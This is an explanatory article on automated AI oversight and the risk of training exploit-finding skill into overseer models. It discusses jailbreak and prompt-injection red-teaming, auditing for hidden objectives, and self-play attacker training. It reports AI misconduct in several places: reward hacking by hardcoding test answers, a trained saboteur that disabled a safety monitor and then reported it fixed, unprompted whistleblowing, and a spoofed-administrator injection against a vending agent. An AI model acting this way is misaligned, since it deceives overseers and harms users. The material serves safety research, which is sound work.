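# The hazard of training exploit-finding skill into AI systems used for oversight

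## What automated oversight is, and what exploit-finding skill means

Automated oversight is the use of AI models to check, grade, investigate or test other AI models. The overseer, or auditor, is the model that does the checking, and the target is the model or system being checked. AI companies use overseers both while they train a model and after they release it. Much of an overseer's work is looking for exploits, which are specific ways of using a flaw to make a system do what its makers did not intend. An overseer that is good at finding exploits helps people fix the flaws, but it could also use the same skill to do serious harm, as could anyone else who gained access to it.

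One reason to automate oversight is that human attention is limited. Companies now run AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks by editing files, running programs and browsing the web. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or outside the reviewer's expertise. Limited human attention also constrains the testing of models before release. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned in 2025 that audits take a lot of researchers' time and that unassisted humans might fail to keep up as the number of models grows. When it released an auditing tool called Petri, Anthropic added that the range of possible behaviours far exceeds what researchers can test by hand.

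Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. An overseer model helps when there is too much for people to read, but when the work is too hard for them to judge, it helps only if they have some reason to trust the overseer.

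Much of the academic literature on automated oversight concerns elaborate schemes such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a human judges the arguments. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a scheme in production. The oversight work that laboratories do give to models is simpler.

### Four jobs

Grading is the narrowest job, in which the overseer scores one piece of work. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, or reward. People once supplied most of the judgements, but Constitutional AI, a method summarised in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), showed that a model working from written principles could replace some of that human judgement.

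In the training described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers ran automatic tests on each program the model wrote, then had a second model, the judge, check the programs that passed for signs of cheating. A program that the judge classed as a successful cheat earned zero. Other judges examined the tasks themselves. When every attempt at a task had failed, they investigated whether the task was really difficult or whether the instructions, the software environment or the grading was at fault.

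Monitoring means watching a model at work after deployment. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) describes a system in which a model reviews the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they end. The model checks each agent's tool use and internal reasoning for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and it passes suspicious cases to people. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, calls the monitoring of agents' reasoning the incumbent oversight mechanism at leading laboratories. A monitor's task is less precisely defined than a grader's, because real work seldom comes with reference answers. A monitor that reviews sessions after they end also can't stop an agent's actions before they take effect.

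*AuditBench* (2026) defines alignment auditing as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors", such as a goal that the target model conceals. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, in which an auditor model invents a scenario, simulates the tools the target calls, and holds a long conversation with it. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's practice, reports about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, 2,300 sessions for each model tested, and roughly 30 dimensions of behaviour. One model investigates and a separate model scores. The investigator has more control than an ordinary user because it can write the target's standing instructions, write parts of the target's side of the conversation, and rewind to try another approach.

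The fourth job is to attack the target. An overseer that does this is called a red-teaming model. It tries to make the target fail, and engineers then train the target on the successful attacks, rewarding it for resisting them. Human red-teamers write such attacks too, but slowly, and training requires many examples. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early automated attacker, which the company built with reinforcement learning to search for exploits against its web-browsing agent so that engineers could patch them before criminals used them.

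In practice, developers do these jobs together. One Anthropic release document from June 2026, for example, has sections on monitoring internal use, an automated behavioural audit, and robustness against adaptive attackers. But red-teaming requires a model to produce attacks, which grading does not.

### The forms an exploit takes

The term "exploit" comes from computer security, and its most familiar use still involves software flaws. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions, one of which covers any mistake in software that permits or causes unintended behaviour. For example, a website might let visitors request a file by name and check that the name is short enough, but not that the file is in the public folder. A visitor who notices can read private files. Security researchers call a flaw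 a zero-day when the software's makers do not yet know of it and so no fix exists.

Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models. A model reads its developer's instructions, its user's request and the text of a web page as one stream, and NIST (2025) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. In a direct injection the user types the hostile instruction, while in an indirect one the attacker plants it in an email or document that the model will later read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing things, more than blunt commands to override the original prompt.

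A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, someone might ask for instructions for a dangerous procedure as dialogue in a play. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection.

Reward hacking happens during training or testing. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines it as earning high reward without completing the intended task. Its examples from coding agents include altering or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and making the program quit early with a signal that means success. When such behaviour earns the same reward as a real solution, training strengthens it just as it would the real solution.

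Written rules have loopholes, which are gaps between what a rule literally checks and what its writers meant it to secure. In *The Big Idea*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier treats the tax code as a kind of program, in which loopholes are vulnerabilities and tax-avoidance strategies are exploits. In a piece for the Belfer Center at Harvard, he sees no reason why developers could not train an AI on the world's tax laws and court rulings and have it search for new loopholes.

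All these cases fit Schneier's general definition of a hack, which is something that a system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. Each form depends on a difference between what the system checks and what its designers meant.

| Form | What the system checks | What its makers meant | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The input has an acceptable shape | Only harmless requests take effect | A patch |
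| Prompt injection | The text reads like an instruction | Only the developer and user give instructions | Further training; fewer permissions for the agent |
| Jailbreak | The request resembles ones the model learned to refuse | The model never gives the harmful help | Further training; filters |
| Reward hack | The score is high | The model did the task | Better tests; a second judge |
| Loophole | The conduct fits the wording | The conduct serves the rule's purpose | An amended rule |

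Exploit-finding skill is the ability to spot that difference and work out how to use it. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), an agent exploiting a loophole in an instruction must represent its own goals, infer the other party's, recognise that the two conflict, and notice that the wording is ambiguous. Two of those steps require understanding what someone else wants. A better understanding of human intentions therefore does not by itself prevent exploitation, since a system needs it as much to exploit loopholes as to follow instructions faithfully.

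It is risky to treat these forms as one skill because they differ in several ways. An exploit for a software flaw often either works or fails, and a machine can confirm which. An injection or a jailbreak may work on some attempts and fail on others, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack works. A court may have to decide whether somebody has abused a loophole. The forms also require different background knowledge. Familiarity with memory errors in old programs, for example, is not much use against a tax code. The common pattern in the table does not establish whether training in one form improves a model at the others, which would have to be tested by experiment.

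### One flawed test

Little separates finding a flaw from abusing it. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year in the modern calendar. A year divisible by four is a leap year, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not.

The agent is scored on four automatic tests, which require its function to return "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2024, 2000 and 1900. The last test is mistaken, because 1900 was not a leap year. A correct function will pass only the first three, so any function that passes all four is wrong. Researchers sometimes build such contradictions deliberately, as in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.

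Suppose three models all detect the error about 1900. One is a grader reviewing a submission with full marks. A correct function must fail the fourth test, so the grader treats the perfect score as a warning and reads the code. If it finds a line that returns "yes" specifically for 1900, the line looks deliberate. If it finds only a check for divisibility by four, the intent is less clear, since a programmer who had forgotten the rule about centuries would write the same thing. The grader can refuse the reward in both cases, because the function is wrong. It would need a record of the author's reasoning to tell whether the author cheated or made a mistake.

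The honest reporter is the agent doing the task. It writes the correct function, leaves the fourth test failing, and tells the developer that 1900 was not a leap year and that the test should expect "no". One of the instructions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) likewise tells agents to stop when they find a flawed test, identify it and explain why it is incorrect. Gomez goes further and gives agents a tool for reporting defects to an independent authority instead of continuing the task.

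The cheater, also an agent doing the task, adds the special line for 1900 and gets full marks. It could instead store the four expected answers in a list, or edit the test file. The honest reporter fails a test, so training will favour the cheater unless somebody reads the reporter's message and corrects the score.

All three models had the same insight, so a test of whether they could detect the flaw would rank them equal. They differed in what they did with it. Researchers call this the difference between capability and propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something when it "tried". A propensity is what the system tends to do, including when nobody has asked for it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication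 skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest.

Capability and propensity need different tests. To measure capability, an evaluator asks the model for an exploit and checks whether it works, though a failure may mean only that the model did not try. To measure propensity, the evaluator sets an ordinary task in which an exploit is available and watches whether the model uses it. The result may hold only for that setting. For example, an agent that reports a bad test when it has a reporting tool may cheat when it has none. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, calls for both measurements because the likelihood of harm depends on both a system's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them.

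### Three questions about the hazard

Training this skill into overseers raises three separate questions about the hazard, one of which is whether the training changes how the model behaves. A developer who rewards a model thousands of times for finding ways around rules hopes it will do so only on request. The training might instead produce a general habit of looking for ways around rules, which the model would carry into tasks where nobody wanted it, including grading other models. Measuring how well the overseer does its job will not answer this question, because the question is about the model's propensities.

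Another question is whether the model can do harm while doing its job, even if its propensities may not be at fault. A red-teaming model that follows its instructions exactly can still damage a stranger's computer if engineers have mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet, or if the instructions are vague about the limits of the target. An auditor that must make a target model misbehave has to set up the conditions for misbehaviour, and if the target's tools are real, the misbehaviour has real consequences. The remedies are mostly better engineering of the test and clearer boundaries for it.

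Other people might obtain the skill by stealing the model, getting access to it under false pretences, or copying the attacks it has produced. The good character of the overseer's developers would then offer little protection. Exploit-finding is a dual-use skill, meaning that the same ability can serve defence or attack, depending on who directs it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) acknowledges that malicious actors could repurpose oversight techniques in general to steer systems toward harmful ends. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the company already keeps its red-teaming model separate from the models it deploys so that adversaries cannot get at the "malicious capabilities" trained into that model.

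## How much attacking skill an overseer needs

If overseers could do their work without being good at attacks, developers could leave the skill out of most of them, which would reduce the hazard. Experiments on jailbreaks suggest that a red-teaming model seldom succeeds unless it is about as capable as its target. Other oversight work may need much less attacking skill. In one audit of a model with a planted fault, teams that could search the training data found the fault in 1.5 to 31 hours of work, while a team that could only chat with the model had not found it after more than 70 hours.

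### Weak attackers and strong targets

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs drawn from 22 attacker models and 29 target models. Each attacker tried to get its target to comply with 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. The attack success rate was the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked, and the researchers kept the best result from four automated methods. They made sure the attackers would not refuse, so that the comparison measured ability. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from engineering to law, given here as a number between 0 and 1.

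More capable models were better attackers. Averaged over the targets, an attacker's success rose in a roughly straight line with its score on the MMLU-Pro exam. The paper reports the correlation between the two as above 0.88 in its introduction and above 0.84 in a later section, and doesn't explain the difference. The later figure is a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is good evidence that better models attack better, but it can't show that the relationship is a straight line.

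More capable models were also harder to attack. The strongest attacker scored about 0.62. The highest success rate any attacker achieved fell gradually as targets' scores approached 0.62, then fell quickly once they passed it.

To predict the success of a given pair, the researchers defined a capability gap. They first converted each exam score with a function called the logit, where ln is the natural logarithm:

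logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The logit stretches the ends of the scale. Raising a score from 0.20 to 0.30 adds about 0.54 to its logit, while the same 0.10 increase from 0.89 to 0.99 adds about 2.5. The researchers reasoned that the second step, from a human expert to near-perfect performance, may be a much bigger increase in capability.

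They then converted the attack success rate in the same way and fitted a straight line for each target:

logit(attack success rate) = k × capability gap + b

Here k is how steeply success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equal. The researchers used a median line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79 for forecasting.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker scores 0.60 and its target scores 0.80. The attacker's logit is ln(1.5), or 0.41, and the target's is ln(4), or 1.39, so the gap is −0.98. Applying the paper's line, which multiplies the gap by 1.73 and subtracts 0.79, gives about −2.49, or a success rate of 8%. The same steps give the other rows below.

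| Attacker's score | Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 71% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.98 | 8% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | −1.79 | 2% |

The last row should worry a developer. A red-teaming model that gets through on 2% of requests makes its target look safe, but by the same line an attacker that matched the target's 0.90 would get through on 31%. A low success rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also knows the attacker was good.

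Human red-teamers have the same problem. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 0.898, which on their line corresponds to a success rate of about 11% against a target scoring 0.95. They expect manual red-teaming to become less effective as models pass human ability.

The percentages are rough. When the researchers fitted lines to individual targets, b ranged from −4.15 for Llama-2-7B to 2.98 for Qwen-2.5-32B. Those values imply success rates of under 2% and about 95% when attacker and target are equal. In 19 of the 27 individual fits, b is above zero, which would put the success rate between equals above 50%. That is hard to reconcile with the 31% from the median line. The slope was positive for every target, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Safety training also appears to matter a great deal. Four early Llama models resisted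 far better than their exam scores predicted, which the researchers tentatively attributed to unusually heavy safety training.

Success at jailbreaking also correlated most strongly with exam scores in the social-science group, in which the researchers included psychology, health and philosophy, and less strongly with scores in science and engineering. The researchers speculate that good attackers draw on persuasion and psychological insight. If they are right, a developer could not keep a model from being good at jailbreaking just by withholding technical knowledge, because that skill would come from the same understanding of people that makes the model useful.

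### Later tests

All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. The target reasoning models from Google and OpenAI outscored every attacker, so the data include no case of one frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time) attacking another.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, ran a more recent test at Google DeepMind, using prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. They built 100 simulated tasks in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to make the target do something unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the injection is meant to make the agent record somebody's vital signs. The researchers chose harmless goals because a model might resist a dangerous-looking instruction after recognising the danger, and they wanted to know whether it would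 ignore an instruction simply because it came from a tool's output and not from the user.

Every target resisted less well as the attacker became more capable, including models that had looked robust on public tests. Human attackers seemed to be nearing their limits by then, since attacks carried over from a public red-teaming competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The greater success of more capable attackers supports the half of the 2025 result that concerns attackers. The half about targets looks weaker, because several open-weight models (models that anyone can download), including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, resisted poorly despite high scores on standard capability tests.

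Attacking also involves separate tasks with different requirements. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, separated diagnosing why an attack failed from proposing the next one. The target itself gave better diagnoses because it could draw on its own observations, constraints and reasoning. Removing the reasoning cut later attack success by 6% to 17%. A separate attacker wrote better proposals. So some of what looks like attacking skill is information about the target, which a developer has and an outsider usually lacks.

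### Checking a flaw and finding one

Much oversight consists of judging what is already in front of the overseer, which is often easier than finding it. For example, the website described earlier lets visitors request files by name but never checks whether the file is public. To find this flaw, someone has to suspect it exists and try different requests, a thousand of which may fail before one works. To confirm a report of the flaw, a checker only has to send the one request in the report and see whether a private file comes back.

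In an experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, a judge model scored the target's replies during each attack and gave the attacker feedback. The researchers kept two attackers fixed and swapped the judge. More capable judges agreed more closely with a neutral judge and were better at picking the most promising of 25 attempts, but the chance that at least one of the 25 would succeed hardly changed. This suggests that a developer can improve a model's judgement without adding much attacking skill. A weak model may still be a poor judge, however, because judging also improved with general ability.

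The argument depends on having a clear sign of success, such as the arrival of a private file. Hidden dispositions give no such sign. *AuditBench*, which tests auditing tools on models with planted behaviours, reports that agents often found it harder to verify evidence than to uncover it. An auditing agent might see the target show its planted behaviour and still dismiss it as incidental. If a model flatters a user, for instance, the auditor must decide whether the flattery is a planted fault or an ordinary flaw, and it can't tell by rerunning the conversation.

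A checker also cannot confirm a flaw until it has been reported, so some person or model has to look for flaws. If the developer does not, a criminal may find them first.

### Searching the training data

Access to the target can replace some of this searching. The clearest demonstration is a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up at Anthropic and describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with a secret objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model.

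The objective concerned reward models, which score another model during training by imitating human judgements. The researchers trained a version of Claude on documents they had written describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. It also exploited the other five, so they concluded that it had picked up a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

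Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One of them agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies. The table gives the working time each team needed to discover that the model had learned about the fictional errors.

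| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | An internal feature led to the documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | Catalogued odd behaviour, then found a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Got the model to leak clues, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

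Team 3 had the weights but succeeded without them, using ordinary conversation and a searchable copy of the data. Even Team 1's quick success may owe less to reading the model's internals than it first seemed. Marks and colleagues later took the sentence Team 1 had fed to the model and ran a simple search for documents with a similar meaning, using a small separate model. One of the incriminating documents ranked twentieth, in a collection where only one document in 10,000 was relevant. The sparse autoencoders did work in some cases where such a search failed, such as a transcript in which the model had merely put chocolate in a recipe.

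Skill at extracting secrets still helped. Teams 2 and 3 got useful hints by writing the opening of the model's reply themselves, so that it would continue in a more revealing way. Team 4 could in principle have won by conversation alone, because the model would describe the fictional research in detail to anyone who knew to ask about it. But without the training data, the team had too many explanations to choose between, and could not rule out, for instance, that somebody had trained each odd behaviour into the model directly. More attacking skill might have solved this problem, but access to the training data would have solved it too.

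Four teams are too few for a firm comparison, and they differed in size and background as well as in access. Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic. Access to the data was unusually helpful in this game because the documents stated the secret objective. Marks and colleagues doubt that keyword searches would be much use on real training data, where an objective may arise from many sources without being stated in any of them.

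### Auditing agents and their tools

Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI investigator, which could chat with the target, search the training data and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internals. A single run succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the developers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the ability to search the data by meaning mattered most to its success. The developers had used this challenge while building the agent, so its score may overstate its ability.

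Anthropic built two other agents at the same time. One wrote tests for a behaviour a researcher specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other, a red-teaming agent, held hundreds of probing conversations at once. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but it left people with many suspicious transcripts to read.

How much access to a model's internals helps is still unsettled. Anthropic's agents have since used a newer interpretability tool to find the root cause in the model from the auditing game without using its training data. But when Anthropic asked agents in other work to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, agents with tools for reading internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

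*AuditBench* offers a broader comparison, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and were further trained not to confess it. An investigating agent examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts for the target and return all the answers. Tools for reading a model's internals did less well overall, though one raised detection of a hidden hostility to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models.

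One planted behaviour shows why varied prompting was so valuable. The model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an agent that never posed as an Anthropic researcher saw nothing unusual. The successful tool had the model write messages as if it were a user, and some of these mentioned working at Anthropic. When the agent sent them back as questions, the model responded with flattery. Finding the right trigger resembles an attacker's search, but here the agent needed a wide range of prompts more than it needed cunning.

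Tools were also less effective when an agent used them than when they were run alone. Agents often used a productive tool five or ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation, or followed a false lead from the tool. An auditor needs some investigative skill to benefit from its access, but much of that skill is patience and good record-keeping.

### Staged situations

In the auditing tool Petri, one model invents scenarios to test another. Anthropic tried it on 14 frontier models with 111 written instructions, covering behaviour such as deception, flattery and resistance to shutdown. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ran from about 0.15 to about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the results provisional, partly because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested.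 Anthropic also said that using current models as auditors fundamentally limits how effective the tests can be.

The most informative result was about whistleblowing. Petri's auditor placed each target in a fictional organisation, gave it a routine job such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report the evidence to outsiders. They did so more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the organisation's leaders were involved. Some tried even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The auditor discovered this by creating a plausible situation and repeatedly changing one detail at a time, which didn't require an exploit.

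However, it is hard to produce a plausible situation if the target is looking for signs of a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes that make the simulations more realistic. An auditor that gets better at producing realistic simulations also gets better at misleading its target about whether it is being tested, which is a kind of deception even though it doesn't involve breaking into any system.

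In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this sort of audit would catch a model working against its developer. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. In one test, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported the problem fixed. Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. A researcher who did not know which model was which then had two hours to review the results.

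The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. Working alone, the auditing agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the problem, so it had the skill to provoke sabotage and recognise it. The agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour of other kinds. The researcher recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had marked as bizarre.

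Part of this difficulty was specific to the experiment, because even the two benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues believe the agent would have succeeded by itself if it had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5. A model that made only small, deniable mistakes would be much harder to catch. Auditors might have to compare its average performance over many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their agents do effectively.

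### What planted faults leave open

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer when they score an auditor, but the score then depends on how they planted the faults. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned their behaviour from documents were substantially easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Before the training against confession, the first group admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test questions and the second on about 9%. The method used to discourage confession also made a difference. A success rate of 50% therefore applies only to those models, and a developer cannot use it to estimate what share of the faults in an ordinary model an audit would find.

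The auditors also knew that the researchers might have planted something. An auditor of a new commercial model has no such hint, and has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is a serious fault.

Petri does find faults that nobody planted, such as the whistleblowing. In July 2026, Anthropic used Petri together with manual work to find more harmful behaviour by frontier models in simulated workplaces. Anthropic has also used the tool in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. These discoveries show that audits are useful, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from them without knowing how many faults the audits missed.

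A more basic gap is that the auditing comparisons above, unlike Panfilov and colleagues' work on jailbreaks, did not vary attacking skill while holding access fixed. The comparisons varied what the auditor could see and which tools it had. The conclusion that auditors can get by with less attacking skill is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### The skill each job requires

Grading requires the least attacking skill of any oversight task. A grader sees one piece of work, often with test results, and has to recognise a cheat but not invent one. In the leap-year example, it needs only to know the calendar and read a few lines of code. A grader that has seen many common tricks is also more likely to suspect a new one. A judge that examines the tests themselves before training starts needs more skill, because it has to find flaws nobody has reported, which is harder than checking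 a given piece of work.

Monitoring is similar as long as the misconduct is visible. In the saboteur audit, the agent was weak at using evidence from single transcripts in its overall verdict. Teaching it to attack would not have fixed this, but sending the highest-scoring transcripts to a person did. Monitors probably need more attacking skill as misconduct becomes subtler, because noticing a security hole disguised as a careless mistake may require knowing how someone would disguise it. Nobody has yet measured how much this skill helps.

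Attacking skill is more useful to an investigator that has less access to the target. A developer's own auditor can search the training data, look inside the model and compare it with earlier versions. An outside auditor with only a chat window has to extract everything by questioning, as Team 4 tried to do. This suggests that a regulator or customer who wants better outside audits could ask for more access before asking for a more dangerous auditor. Whatever its access, the auditor must be good at provoking behaviour that the target rarely shows, which overlaps with attacking even when the auditor exploits no flaw.

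Only red-teaming clearly requires strong attacking skill. A red-teaming model has to be at least as good as the attackers its target will meet after release, and those attackers improve while the target stays the same. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears. Developers can meet part of the requirement by using their most capable general model as the attacker, but a model trained for red-teaming can do better. OpenAI found that GPT-Red produced more working attacks than either human red-teamers or GPT-5.5.

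## How attacking skill is trained into a model

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other, each making the other's task harder. The company described the model in July 2026, on a web page and in a longer paper. GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections, though its training also included some jailbreaks.

### One round of self-play

Each round starts from an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web or repairing a program. OpenAI already had a large collection of these tasks for training its production models, and it turned them into contests between an attacker and a defender. In one published example, a user asks an agent, the defender, to write a PDF agenda for a youth flag-football camp. After the agent searches the web for drills, the training software pauses it and lets the attacker rewrite one search result. The attacker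 tries to steal the camp's registration fees by getting the agent to write an agenda that directs them to an account the attacker chooses.

The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original search result. It has a terminal for writing files and running code, and a tool for testing draft attacks on the defender. The tool returns a record of what the defender did, feedback from judge models, and often the probabilities the defender gave to each piece of text. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, and only the final attack counts towards the score. In other contests, GPT-Red wrote scripts that tested many variants at once, and in one it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

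Even an attacker model with no special training improves with practice. OpenAI gave one such model a fixed number of tries at each test case and measured the share of cases in which at least one try worked. This share was higher when the model could learn from each try than when it made the same number of independent tries, and the difference grew with the number of tries.

After the attacker submits its final version, the software checks that the attack follows the contest rules. An invalid attack earns zero. The software inserts a valid attack into the search result, and the defender continues its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and still completes the task. If the defender didn't have to complete the task, it could score well by refusing to read web pages at all. Reinforcement learning then updates both models,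 and another round begins.

### Attacks that break the rules

The attacker may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It may not rewrite the user's standing instructions to the agent or alter how the search tool works, because a criminal who plants text on a web page can do neither. If the software allowed such changes, GPT-Red could win easily by making them, and engineers would learn nothing about real attacks from those wins. The validity check therefore guards against reward hacking by GPT-Red.

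OpenAI uses ordinary code and language models to reject invalid attacks. The jailbreak contests needed two extra filters. One rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly write.

OpenAI considers its checks highly effective, though it assessed them qualitatively and gives no error rate. Its attacker models still found gaps in the scoring. In one contest, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won, although few people would call the reply a failure. OpenAI says its attacker models often exploit ambiguous cases like this. A developer that trains an attacker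 should expect it to exploit the scoring as well as the target, and will need another overseer to watch for that.

### Why one defender is too few

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. A production model trained on the results would have learned to resist that class and little else. OpenAI found that including many defenders, each robust to different attacks, made the attacker look for each defender's particular weaknesses. To check this, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to the original defender.

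Whether the defender keeps learning also matters. In smaller experiments, attackers from late in self-play were better than early ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender. Defenders from self-play also ended up more robust than those trained against a general model instructed to attack, even when that model could practise. This comparison is OpenAI's most direct evidence that training an attacker is worthwhile, but it used a smaller GPT-5-series defender and covered only direct injections.

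For the full training run, OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of earlier models and GPT-5.5 itself. The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of recent GPT-5 production models. OpenAI calls it the largest published reinforcement learning run devoted to safety. The researchers mixed in some ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay honest and keep following instructions. The published evaluations measure how well GPT-Red attacks, so they don't show whether the ordinary tasks had that effect.

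### Tests against people and working systems

The best-known result comes from a rerun of a public red-teaming competition held in late 2025. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios on its own systems and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those used to train GPT-Red.

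The conditions limit what this comparison shows about human ability. The organisers fixed the scenarios in advance, so nobody could gain by thinking of a new place to attack. OpenAI warns in its paper that people may still find kinds of scenario or attack that GPT-Red would not consider. GPT-5.1 was also several releases old by July 2026.

OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a working system, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, orders stock and sets prices. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a close simulation of it in which to test messages. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item to the minimum price of $0.50, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The successful attack used false details to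 make a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the result. Few outside attackers would have such an accurate simulation, so the test mainly shows that attacks developed in one can work on the real system.

GPT-Red has had less training on attacks hidden in images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), OpenAI will keep using human testers to cover image and multi-turn attacks. A target that withstands GPT-Red may still be vulnerable to slow persuasion over a long conversation, which is an obvious method for a patient criminal.

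### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

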